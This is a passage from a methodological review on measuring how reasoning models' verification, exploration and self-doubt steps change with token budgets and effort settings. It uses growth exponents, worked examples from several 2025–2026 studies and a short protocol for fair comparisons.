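A check that usually confirms a result may still be worth the tokens it uses if it occasionally catches an error. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and reduced average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH500, the easiest of the five sets, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled. Some of the loss may have come from the detector misclassifying intermediate results as answers.

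*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of existing traces on olympiad problems improved accuracy for both models tested. However, the traces came from prompts with a lot of additional text, which had made the reasoning shorter and self-checks less common, so they may have contained more uncaught errors than usual.

Additional checks can also lower accuracy. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Qwen3-4B made a second pass over its attempts at grade-school problems. Accuracy rose from 15.8% to 52.6% on attempts that had run out of tokens, but fell from 95.7% to 94.6% on completed ones. On everyday-knowledge questions, the second pass changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong, and overall accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. The second pass was a separate call to the model, so checks within a trace may have different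 effects.

Checks that confirm an answer might also help a model decide when to stop, but tests based on changed answers wouldn't detect this effect. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* reports that models follow a provisional answer with a word such as "wait" or "but" at least half of the time, and a final answer about 2% of the time or less. This is partly true by definition, since an answer followed by more work is seldom the final one. The paper also finds that the internal directions for confidence and for commitment to an answer are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Stopping may therefore depend on more than the model's confidence, but these results don't show that a passed check triggers it.

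Some of the benefit of reflection may come during training, when models learn from traces that contain it. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces that ended at different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth, and kept the amount of training text equal. Ending at the sixth candidate instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer reflection exposes a model to more ways of solving a problem.

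*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical defence of expressions of doubt that reveal no error. A contradiction or a failed check gives the model a visible reason to correct itself. But many wrong traces contain no such signal, because each step follows plausibly from the last while the argument moves away from the right answer. In these cases, the model can recover only if it expresses doubt without a visible reason, for example by writing "Wait, is that correct?"

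Their proof uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the answer. It assumes that each expression of doubt reduces the entropy by at least δ as long as the entropy is above a threshold η, and that the model writes one with a probability of at least ρ at every step. The entropy then falls by at least ρδ per step on average. If it starts at H₀, the expected number of steps until it reaches the threshold is at most:

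(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

If entropy starts at 3 bits, the threshold is 0.5 bits, and each step has a 2% chance of a doubt that reduces entropy by 0.25 bits, the limit is 2.5 / (0.02 × 0.25) = 500 steps. This limit holds even if no contradiction ever appears, so occasional doubts are enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that doubt is informative. The proof also assumes that uncertainty never rises, but a real model's uncertainty can rise after it questions a correct step. Entropy measures only how certain the model is, so it can be low even when the answer is wrong.

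The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of successful self-corrections began without a visible error. However, on average only 24.4% of the doubts raised without a visible error occurred in traces that had gone wrong. Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that a noisy signal is still better than none when nothing else reveals the error.

They also cut off wrong solutions by two base models at various points and inserted a short expression of doubt that didn't identify the error. About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer. Some recovered without the added doubt because the model got another try, but almost none did when the cut came 90% of the way through. The added doubt therefore made the clearest difference late in the trace. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the result doesn't show how many correct solutions the same words would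 have spoiled.

Finally, Kim, Luo and colleagues trained models on 800 correct traces that the models themselves had written under an instruction not to express doubt. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the 30 AIME 2024 problems fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 correct answers to 13. However, the training may have removed more than doubt, because it used only problems that the model could solve without expressing any, and these were probably the easier ones.

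## Designing a fair comparison across budgets

Even with reliable labels, a fair comparison between budgets depends on which measure researchers use, how they make traces longer or shorter, and which traces they compare. Any of these choices can create an apparent change in the mix of step types or hide a real one.

### Putting growth into numbers

Suppose a trace has T tokens and N steps. Of these, n steps are of one type, such as verification, and together they contain t tokens. Then:

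count = n

density = n / T (often multiplied by 1,000 to give steps per thousand tokens)

share of tokens = t / T

share of steps = n / N

A step type's share of tokens equals its density multiplied by the average length of its steps, t / n. Its share of steps depends partly on how the model writes the other types. If the model starts writing its calculations in fewer, longer sentences, the total number of steps, N, falls and verification's share of steps rises, even though the checks are the same.

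A growth exponent combines the change in count and the change in length:

b = log(n₂ / n₁) / log(T₂ / T₁)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the counts in traces of length T₁ and T₂. In the examples below, a model writes 10 checks in a 1,000-token trace, then writes a 4,000-token trace on the same problem with a larger budget.

| Checks in 4,000 tokens | Growth exponent | Checks per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
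| 20 | 0.5 | Fall from 10 to 5 |
| 40 | 1 | Stay at 10 |
| 80 | 1.5 | Rise from 10 to 20 |

Density rises with length if the exponent is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, even if the count goes up. Replacing n with t in the formula gives the same test for the share of tokens. Swapping the long and short traces doesn't change the exponent, so the formula also works for studies that shorten traces.

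The exponent is unreliable when the two trace lengths are close. If a trace grows by 10% and its checks increase from 20 to 21, the exponent is 0.51. With 23 checks, it is 1.47, so two more checks reverse the conclusion. The formula also fails when a count is zero, which is common for rare step types in short traces. Researchers can avoid zero counts by averaging over many traces before calculating the exponent.

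### A worked example: the Adaptive Length Penalty

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, trained a small mathematics model with a penalty for every token it wrote. The penalty was larger on problems the model usually solved, to shorten its responses to easy problems while allowing longer ones to hard problems. On average, its responses shrank to 49% of their previous length. Xiang and colleagues then counted words and phrases associated with different kinds of step. The last two columns are calculated from their counts and the 49% figure.

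| | Before | After | Change per token | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 82.9 | 43.2 | +6% | 0.91 |
| Conclusion | 36.6 | 17.0 | −5% | 1.07 |
| Problem set-up | 17.1 | 7.9 | −6% | 1.08 |
| Planning | 24.0 | 10.8 | −8% | 1.12 |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | −22% | 1.35 |
| Verification | 7.1 | 2.4 | −31% | 1.52 |

In Xiang and colleagues' counts, the model kept 52% of its exploration phrases and 45% of its planning phrases, and verification shrank most. Because its responses were half as long, the model used exploration phrases slightly more often per token than before. These counts don't support the contrast Xiang and colleagues draw between the two types. They describe planning as relatively well preserved and interpret the drop in exploration as a sign that the model pursues fewer dead ends.

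The result for exploration is fragile. If the responses had shrunk to 52% of their original length instead of 49%, the density of exploration would not have changed. The density of verification would have stayed the same only if they had shrunk to 34%.

The responses also shrank unevenly. On MATH-500, the easiest of the three problem sets, they fell to 28% of their original length, compared with 58% on AIME and 64% on OlympiadBench. If each set supplied the same number of problems, MATH-500's share of the total text would fall from 24% to 13%. More of the text would come from hard problems, where models tend to explore more, so the overall density of exploration could rise even if it stayed the same on every problem. Comparing each problem with itself and then averaging avoids this error.

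The response lengths come from runs limited to 4,096 tokens, and the original model averaged 3,906 on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its responses. If the phrase counts come from the same runs, the "before" column leaves out whatever the model would have written next, which may well have included checks. The phrase lists also overlap, since "alternatively" counts as both exploration and backtracking.

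### How cutting off a trace removes its checks

Cutting traces off at a limit is the easiest way to enforce a budget, but it changes the mix of step types even if the model does nothing differently. Li and colleagues found that exploration comes mostly early in a trace and verification mostly late. The invented trace below follows this pattern.

| Part of the trace | Tokens of exploration | Tokens of verification |
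|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–1,000 | 250 | 20 |
| Tokens 1,001–2,000 | 150 | 60 |
| Tokens 2,001–3,000 | 70 | 120 |
| Tokens 3,001–4,000 | 30 | 300 |

Now suppose a researcher stops this trace at different points and calculates the shares:

| Limit | Share of exploration | Share of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 tokens | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 3,000 tokens | 15.7% | 6.7% |
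| None | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Cutting one trace off at different budgets shows where in the trace the checks occur, but not how a model uses a larger budget. The model had no information about the limit when it generated the trace. Verification's share of the steps appears to grow sixfold with the budget, while exploration's halves, even though the trace is the same each time.

In practice, a limit also cuts off some traces and leaves others complete. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found that 77% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, continued past 2,048 tokens and 19% past 8,192. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, an average over all traces would therefore mix about four fifths that were complete with one fifth that were not. Leaving out the incomplete traces would leave mostly questions that need little reasoning.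 A researcher can get around this by comparing only questions on which the model finished at both budgets, although the result then applies only to those questions.

Limits also explain much of the best-known evidence that longer reasoning helps. Muennighoff and colleagues forced a model to stop or to keep reasoning, and found that accuracy rises with the budget. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes that rise mainly, and perhaps entirely, to the forced stops. Much of the rise therefore reflects the harm of interrupting a model rather than the benefit of giving it more time than it would normally use.

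### What the other controls change besides length

Researchers can set a token limit in the prompt, but models may exceed it. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to use at most 512 tokens on the science questions, its median trace was about 3,740 tokens, and only 1.9% of the traces stayed within the limit. When they allowed it 16,384 tokens, the median was 3,925. With no limit in the prompt, it was about 4,490. The model wrote less when the prompt mentioned a budget, but the size of the budget had little effect on trace length.

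The rest of a prompt's wording can affect trace length more than the number it gives. On a broader set of exam questions, an instruction to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly reduced the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679, while no prompt with a number reduced it below 857. Wording can also prescribe the steps that a study is trying to measure. Carlon and colleagues list a prompt with instructions to explore alternatives and check the answer carefully. If a researcher used it to obtain long traces, a rise in exploration and verification would mainly show that the model follows instructions.

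Forcing a model to continue can inflate measures of its reflection, because a keyword list would count words the researchers added as the model's own. *Does Thinking More always help?* (2025) describes two versions, in which researchers add "Wait" either a chosen number of times or until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens. Suppose a trace has 10 "waits" in 4,000 tokens, and a researcher adds 6 more to extend it to 6,000. Even if the model writes no more "waits" itself, the density rises from 2.5 to 2.7 per thousand tokens.

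Leaving out the inserted words solves only part of the problem. "Wait" comes just after the model has settled on an answer, so it is likely to prompt a check of that answer. With a larger budget but no such prompt, the model might do something else.

Retraining can change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to length. The new model has trained on more problems and received more rewards for correct answers than the old one. A fairer comparison would use a second model with the same additional training but no length penalty.

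### What an effort setting does

Effort settings look like a cleaner control, since users change only one word or number. But developers produce them in very different ways, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* summarises:

| Model | How its developers produce effort levels |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Train the model to follow an effort keyword in its instructions |
| Qwen3 | Interrupt the reasoning when it reaches a token limit |
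| DeepSeek-V4 | Train specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then distil them |
| Kimi K3 | Penalise runs that exceed a token budget for the problem, including text written to call tools |
| Inkling | Give the model a numerical effort value during reinforcement learning and charge it for each token |

Qwen3's budgets have the same problem as any other cut-off. In the other models, an effort level can select both a length and a way of working learned in training. Comparing levels still shows what users get when they change the setting, but it doesn't establish that the extra tokens caused the difference. "High" in one model may also have little in common with "high" in another.

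Agents can also use the additional tokens for either longer output or more turns. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* reports that on τ²-bench, where agents converse with simulated users, higher effort made the output longer but left the number of turns almost unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, higher effort increased the number of turns.

The number of checks per token depends on whether higher effort makes an agent's turns longer or more numerous. Suppose an agent makes one check per turn, and higher effort doubles its tokens. If each turn becomes twice as long, the density of checks halves. If the agent takes twice as many turns, the density stays the same. Studies of agents should report turns as well as tokens, because the agent makes one check per turn in both cases.

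Turning reasoning off can make a run longer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, on tasks it solved at every setting.

### Checking that the budget changed

Before comparing step types, researchers need to check that the effort setting changed the length of the traces. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, did this with two gpt-oss models on six sets of short reasoning tasks. They divided the average trace length at high effort by the average at low effort. For arithmetic the ratio was about 1, so the setting had almost no effect on length. For some logic and relational tasks, where traces were longer to begin with, the ratio was higher but still modest.

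Hu and Wang studied whether trace lengths match the time people need for the same tasks, and found nearly the same match at every effort level. They point out that such a result means little if the effort setting didn't change the length of the traces. The same is true of step types. If verification's share is identical at low and high effort on arithmetic problems, the reason could be that the traces are equally long.

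Hu and Wang conclude that effort sets an upper limit that a model need not reach. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* describes it as closer to a fixed multiplier, because higher settings cost more even on tasks that the models solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

The difference may come from the tasks. Hu and Wang used short problems such as simple sums, while the other study used competition mathematics, graduate-level science and long agent tasks. Carlon and colleagues also found that, on harder questions, effort clearly affected when gpt-oss models finished. It therefore makes sense to check each model on each set of tasks.

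A token limit can be just as misleading as an effort label. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) gave models up to 1,024, 8,192 or 24,576 tokens for reasoning on multiple-choice questions. With the 8,192-token limit, the models used between 590 and 1,611 tokens on average, or 7% to 20% of the limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 added only 342 to 788 tokens per question. An older version of GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions when Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning.

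T in the formulas has to be the number of tokens the model wrote, not the number it was allowed. Suppose a researcher raises the limit eightfold, and trace length and the number of checks both double. The growth exponent is log 2 / log 2 = 1, so the density of checks hasn't changed. If the researcher uses the limits instead, the exponent becomes log 2 / log 8, or about 0.33, and checks seem to have become less dense.

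### Same problems, several runs

Comparing attempts at different problems can hide an effect. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, analysed 4,091 attempts by people at 400 visual puzzles. On any given puzzle, successful attempts took longer than failed ones, but people also solved the easier puzzles faster and more often. These tendencies nearly cancelled out across all puzzles, so time appeared almost unrelated to success.

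Differences in problem difficulty can create an apparent effect where there is almost none. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examined a method that predicts from a model's internal activity, after only four tokens, whether its answer will be correct. Across problems, the method ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one about 85% of the time. Among attempts at the same problem, this fell to about 50%, which is chance. The method had mostly detected how hard the problem was, and step-type profiles could also reflect difficulty in this way.

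Wang used a regression to separate the effects of length from those of the problem and the model. At comparable lengths, failed model traces on the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more hedging phrases (such as "wait" and "hmm") per thousand characters than successful ones. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) makes a similar adjustment in studying how a model's internal state changes during reasoning, because greater trace length by itself alters the measurements.

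Adjusting for trace length can remove the effect that a comparison between budgets is meant to measure. If the density of verification steps rises only because traces get longer, a regression that holds length constant will show no difference between budgets. Researchers should report the unadjusted change first, since the adjusted figure shows only whether traces of equal length differ between budgets.

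Repeated runs matter because a model can solve the same problem very differently on two attempts with the same budget. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* ran each agent task only once per setting. Moving GPT-5.6-sol from its second-highest effort level to the highest gained five tasks and lost eight. But when the paper examined four runs per setting on another set of tasks, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. Two runs at the same setting give a baseline. If verification's share differs by 3 points between them, a 3-point difference between budgets is no evidence of a change.

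Labelling more sentences doesn't make up for having too few problems, because the sentences within a trace depend on one another. A study with 100,000 labelled sentences from 50 problems still has a sample of only 50 problems. Carlon and colleagues therefore averaged the runs for each problem first, then estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems.

### Comparing traces at the same point

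A model with a larger budget might work differently from the start, or it might work in the same way for longer. Comparing whole traces can't separate these possibilities, so Carlon and colleagues compared traces at the same length. They let gpt-oss models finish a question at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort trace on that question at the same number of tokens and made the model answer. The low- and medium-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the answers from the cut traces.

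This seems to suggest that the model reasons more efficiently at lower effort. But the lower-effort trace had reached its natural end, while the high-effort trace was usually still in progress. To separate these effects, Carlon and colleagues stopped all traces at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which traces had finished:

| At 512 tokens | Contribution to lower effort's lead |
|---|---|
| Only the lower-effort trace had finished | 3.4 to 15.8 points |
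| Neither had finished | −1.0 to 3.2 points |
| Both had finished | −1.5 to 0.1 points |

The ranges cover two models, two sets of questions and two effort levels. Most of low effort's lead came from finishing sooner. When neither trace had finished, no difference in accuracy was statistically clear. High effort could still be more accurate if the model had time to finish.

The concise prompt for Qwen3-14B had a different effect. At 512 tokens it raised accuracy by 3.8 points overall, and by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither trace had finished. The prompt therefore seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the stopping point.

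Researchers can compare step types across budgets by looking at the same number of opening tokens in each trace. In the first 256 tokens of gpt-oss-20b's traces, Carlon and colleagues found that phrases suggesting an alternative strategy became more common per thousand words as effort increased, while digits and mathematical operators became rarer. A text classifier given only the first 64 tokens could identify the effort level about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is some evidence that higher effort brings more exploration early on, not just more text at the end.

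However, the phrases used to identify alternative strategies agreed only weakly with a language model's annotations (a correlation of 0.19), and those for verification did not agree reliably. Some low-effort traces may also have ended within 256 tokens. The comparison would then be between complete solutions, including their calculations, and the openings of much longer ones.

Keeping only pairs in which neither trace has finished avoids this, but few such pairs are left at greater lengths. In the comparison of Qwen3-14B's traces with and without a stated limit, only 25 of the 198 science questions had pairs still running at 8,192 tokens, and one at 16,384. Dividing each trace into tenths keeps every question, but the last tenth of a long trace may contain more text than an entire short one. Using both methods makes sense because the first compares equal amounts of work and the second compares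 similar stages of a solution.

### Comparing a continuation with a fresh start

If a trace succeeds shortly after a check or a new idea, it is tempting to credit that step. But the model may simply have had enough tokens left to finish. Bulut tested this with two small models on 89 mathematics problems:

1. Bulut cut a trace after t tokens and had the model continue it four times, with 1,024 more tokens for reasoning each time.
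2. The same model also attempted the problem from scratch, with budgets of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.
3. Bulut then compared the success rates at the same total number of tokens:

advantage = success rate of continuations − success rate of fresh attempts with t + 1,024 tokens

Suppose three of four continuations from token 2,000 succeed, but only one of four fresh attempts with 3,024 tokens does. The advantage of continuing is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the threshold Bulut used for a substantial benefit.

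Several traces seemed to contain a breakthrough, a point after which most continuations succeeded. Yet one of the models could solve the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of its traces when given 4,096 more tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem met Bulut's criteria for reasoning whose value a fresh attempt could not replace.

In all nine cases where Bulut could match the totals exactly, continuing from the earlier steps succeeded more often than starting again. But with a larger budget, fresh attempts usually reached a high success rate too, so the earlier steps mostly saved tokens and seldom led to solutions that fresh attempts couldn't reach. Both models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

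The fresh attempts also showed that a larger budget can help one model much more than another. Excluding problems that a model solved almost at once, Ministral-3 solved none with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12%. Many of Ministral-3's longer traces are therefore successes, while most of Gemma-4's are still failures. If the mix of steps changed in opposite directions in the two models, this difference could be the reason.

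### A short protocol

1. Use the same problems at every budget. Calculate the change for each problem before averaging.
2. Run each problem several times at each budget, and use the differences between runs at the same budget to judge how much variation to expect.
3. Measure the tokens the model wrote, leave out any words that researchers inserted, and set aside tasks on which the length hardly changed.
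4. Analyse finished and unfinished traces separately, and report how many there are of each at every budget.
5. Compare a sample of labels with human labels at each budget.
6. Report both density and share for every step type, with separate results for verification and exploration.

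## What changes when the same model is given more or less compute

Telling a model how many tokens to use often has little effect, as Carlon and colleagues found with Qwen3-14B. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small reasoning model to follow such requests. It can solve a problem in about 500 or 4,000 tokens, depending only on the number in the prompt, so researchers can compare its short and long solutions without cutting any off.

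### Writing to a requested length

The model, also called L1, has 1.5 billion parameters. Aggarwal and Welleck gave it mathematics problems with the added instruction "Think for n tokens", where n was a random number between 100 and 4,000. They trained it with this reward:

reward = c − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer that is 500 tokens too long or too short scores 0.85, and one that is off by 2,000 tokens scores 0.4. After training, the average length of L1's solutions to mathematics problems was within about 3% of the requested length, although individual solutions were further off.

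Aggarwal and Welleck then compared how often common reasoning words occurred, relative to length, in outputs of 512 and 4,096 tokens. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

| Words | Frequency at 4,096 tokens compared with 512 | Count compared with 512 | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction and verification | About 2 times | About 16 times | About 1.33 |
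| Conclusion | 2 to 10 times | 16 to 80 times | 1.33 to 2.11 |
| Exploration, except "alternatively" | Mostly lower | Mostly less than 8 times | Mostly below 1 |
| "Alternatively" | Not lower | At least 8 times | At least 1 |

When L1 uses 8 times as many tokens, verification words become twice as frequent, so it writes 16 times as many of them. Their number grows as the token count raised to the power log 16 / log 8, or about 1.33.

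On this evidence, a larger budget increases the share of verification and reduces the share of exploration. Xiang and colleagues' word counts showed a similar pattern, with exponents of 1.52 for verification and 0.91 for exploration. However, they compared a model before and after retraining, while L1 is the same model at both lengths.

The calculation assumes that the frequencies are per token. Aggarwal and Welleck call them "normalized" but don't give a formula in the main text. If they meant occurrences per solution, the exponent for verification would be log 2 / log 8, or 0.33, and its density would have fallen by three quarters. The per-token reading is more plausible, because otherwise solutions eight times as long would contain fewer of most exploration words.

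Keywords are also a weak measure of exploration, because words such as "maybe" can reflect only tone. The exception is "alternatively", which is one of the clearer signs that a model is trying something else. The problem with the verification group is that it combines checks with corrections.

L1's training may explain some of the additional checks. The reward falls when a solution is shorter than requested, so if L1 solves an easy problem in 600 tokens and the prompt asks for 4,000, it gets a higher reward by filling the rest, and going over the answer again is an easy way to do that. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats the requested length as an upper limit, which might check less because it is free to stop early, but they don't specify which version they used for the word counts.

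Conclusion words become more common with a larger budget, even though a solution needs only one conclusion. L1 may restate its answer after every check. Its short outputs often end with the bare answer and no write-up, which leaves little room for words like "therefore".

L1 is only one small model, and this comparison doesn't cover much longer traces. Its long solutions, at 4,096 tokens, are less than half as long as DeepSeek-R1's average response to the olympiad problems.

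### Making a model continue

In s1, Muennighoff and colleagues appended "Wait", which is practically an instruction to recheck the answer the model has just reached. If they had appended "Alternatively", the model might have used the same extra tokens to try a different method.

Forced continuation therefore shows how a model responds to a prompt that casts doubt on its reasoning. To find out how the model would use a larger budget without such a prompt, researchers have to leave the types of step unspecified, as the prompts for L1 do.

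Aggarwal and Welleck similarly object that repeatedly inserting the same word risks rigid patterns of reasoning. When they applied the s1 method to the model from which they had trained L1, it was 20 to 25 percentage points less accurate than L1 at 512 and 1,024 tokens. But they attribute much of this gap to s1 cutting traces off in the middle of an argument, so the gap is not good evidence about the effect of adding "Wait".

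### Thinking budgets and effort settings

Providers' controls also let the model choose its steps, but they may hardly change the length of the trace. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave reasoning models 30 decision-making scenarios with different limits on reasoning tokens and recorded their average token use.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 | Change from smallest to largest limit |
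|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 | +42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 | +2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 | +4% |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 | +9% |

Raising the limit eightfold lengthened the reasoning of three of the four models by less than 10%, so labelling these traces would have meant comparing almost the same amount of reasoning at each limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also exceeded the smallest limit in most of their responses.

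Kraishan measured how far irrelevant details in a scenario swayed the models, but did not label reasoning steps. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of these details. In five scenarios, an irrelevant number tended to pull the model's estimate towards it. Instructing the model to restate every number before answering reduced this effect in all five. With so few scenarios, the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), but it suggests that adding a particular kind of step can help where adding tokens does not.

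*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani et al., 2026) examines reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b at low and medium effort. The model answered 31,372 multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes. Some don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A language model then checked each trace for six behaviours.

The behaviour closest to verification was acknowledging a possible bias, as in "I should be careful not to assume based on stereotypes." This appeared in 1.5% of traces at low effort and 7.1% at medium effort. Ramineni and colleagues found no overthinking even at medium effort. They define overthinking as excessive doubt or complexity, which includes returning to the same answer options more than three times.

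The nearly fivefold increase in acknowledgements of bias may be entirely due to empty traces at low effort. The average trace had 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, but the median at low effort was 0, so at least half of those traces contained nothing to label. If three quarters of them were empty, the model acknowledged bias in 6% of the rest, which is close to the 7.1% at medium effort. The remark about stereotypes also resembles monitoring more than verification, since it checks no particular claim. The annotator's agreement with human labels for this behaviour was only moderate (kappa 0.46).

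These labelled comparisons don't answer the main question for written problems, because none of the three studies measured the shares of verification and exploration in complete traces as a model that was already reasoning got a larger budget. Li and colleagues only switched Qwen3-32B's reasoning on and off, Carlon and colleagues counted phrases at the start of gpt-oss traces, and Ramineni and colleagues had no label for exploration. The word counts for L1 are more direct evidence, despite their limits.

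### More evaluation in agents' visible text

The labelled evidence for agents is stronger. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested eight models on 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents carry out from a command line, and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, which require changes to real software. For each model and task, it compared a run at the lowest effort level that includes reasoning with a run at the highest labelled level. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the steps using Act-ONOMY, Gao and colleagues' codebook for agents. Labels for both runs were available for 468 of the 480 model-task pairs.

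The researchers calculated each behaviour group's share of the labelled prose in each run, then averaged the change in share across tasks. The share for evaluating changed most, and they conclude that agents focus more on verification at higher effort. Every run counts equally in the average, so a few very long runs could not dominate this result.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers sampled the tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping both runs of a task together. They calculated the average change in this sample and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 90% of these averages form the interval, and the researchers marked a change if its interval excluded zero.

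This standard is fairly lenient and isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons, so among ten groups of behaviours, about one would get a mark by chance even if nothing had changed. The range of effort also differs between models. GLM-5.2's lowest setting with reasoning is called "high", so its comparison covers only the step from "high" to "max".

The researchers also counted three labels within evaluating: planning a check, running a command to check something, and confirming that a result matches expectations. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both settings, the average count per run rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the count rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average count rose for all eight models, both on tasks they passed at both settings and on tasks they failed at both.

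The counts are harder to interpret than the shares. One test can receive all three labels if the agent announces it, runs it and comments on the result, so 12.3 labels could represent as few as four tests. An agent that described each test more fully would get a higher count without testing more.

The runs also became more expensive, and probably longer. Between low effort and the highest level tested, Claude Sonnet 5's average cost tripled on Terminal-Bench tasks it solved at every setting, while its number of checks nearly doubled on tasks it passed twice. If the number of tokens it wrote also tripled, its checks per token fell by about 40%. Cost is only a rough guide to the number of tokens written, because users also pay for the model to reread the earlier part of the run at every turn.

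### Labels for an agent's full reasoning

The evaluation shares describe only the agents' visible prose. At least four of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6, have hidden reasoning, so checks made there could not be labelled. If a model moves its planning into hidden reasoning at higher effort, evaluation will make up more of the visible text even if the agent evaluates no more than before. This could explain part of the change in shares, but not the higher counts of checks.

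*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* studied Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose full reasoning is available, at four settings from no reasoning to maximum effort. From no reasoning to low effort, the share of visible steps that interpreted information from tools fell on all five sets of tasks, apparently because the model did more of this work in its reasoning.

With access to the reasoning, they could also label it directly. They sorted the reasoning in each turn into eight types, including these five:

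- Verify: checking whether a result matches expectations, before any problem has appeared
- Recover: responding after something has gone wrong, which includes switching to a different approach
- Retrieve: looking up information
- Interpret: making sense of what a tool has returned
- Derive: drawing a conclusion from information already available

The type whose share grew most with effort depended on the task:

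| Tasks | Type with the largest increase |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Verify |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Retrieve |
| MCP-Atlas (open-ended tasks with many tools) | Interpret |
| Claw-Eval (general tool use) | Interpret |

The share of derive steps fell or barely changed on every task. This fits the finding that agents evaluate more at higher effort, but software repair is the only task where checking gained more share than any other step type. The difference makes sense because an agent can test a repair by running the code, but often needs to look up another fact in a database to answer a customer.

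The mix of steps may also depend on whether higher effort adds turns or lengthens them. Kimi K3 takes more turns at higher effort on SWE-bench Verified, but mainly longer ones on τ²-bench. In a repair task, extra turns give the agent more chances to run tests and more results to check. Some of the growth in Verify may therefore come from having more to check, rather than from a greater tendency to check at any given point.

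### Does higher effort bring more exploration?

Neither set of labels for agents captures exploration well. Act-ONOMY splits it across several categories, and the eight types for Kimi K3 have no category for it. The Recover type covers changes of approach only after something has gone wrong, so it would not apply to an agent that considered three approaches before choosing one.

The closest evidence from Kimi K3 concerns what the researchers call detours, exploratory work that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. As effort rose, detours generally made up a smaller share of the removable text in the reasoning, while repetition of things already in the context made up a larger share. This suggests that the extra reasoning didn't consist mainly of failed ideas. But these shares cover only removable text, so they leave out exploration that succeeded.

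Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, studied exploration through agents' actions. They gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_x9", and the agents had to work out what each one did by trying it. Each agent had five tasks in a row, with at most 100 actions per task. In one version, seven of the names switched to different tools between tasks.

To find a tool whose name has changed, the agent can call the tool's old name, see which tool runs, then call that second tool's old name, and so on. If the agent knew all the names beforehand, this finds the tool in at most six extra calls. The table shows what Claude Sonnet 5 did in this version of the test.

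| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 28 tools | 27.9 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Calls to names it had already tried | 164.2 | 133.9 | 131.7 |
| How often it called the next name in the chain within three actions | 14.0% | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| Sets of five tasks in which it ran out of actions | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Claude Sonnet 5 completed more tasks at high effort while making about a fifth fewer calls to names it had already tried. These counts seem to conflict with Toh and colleagues' claim, in their abstract, that more reasoning only amplifies brute-force search. The coverage figures reveal little about exploration, because the model had tried nearly every tool even at low effort and coverage could hardly increase.

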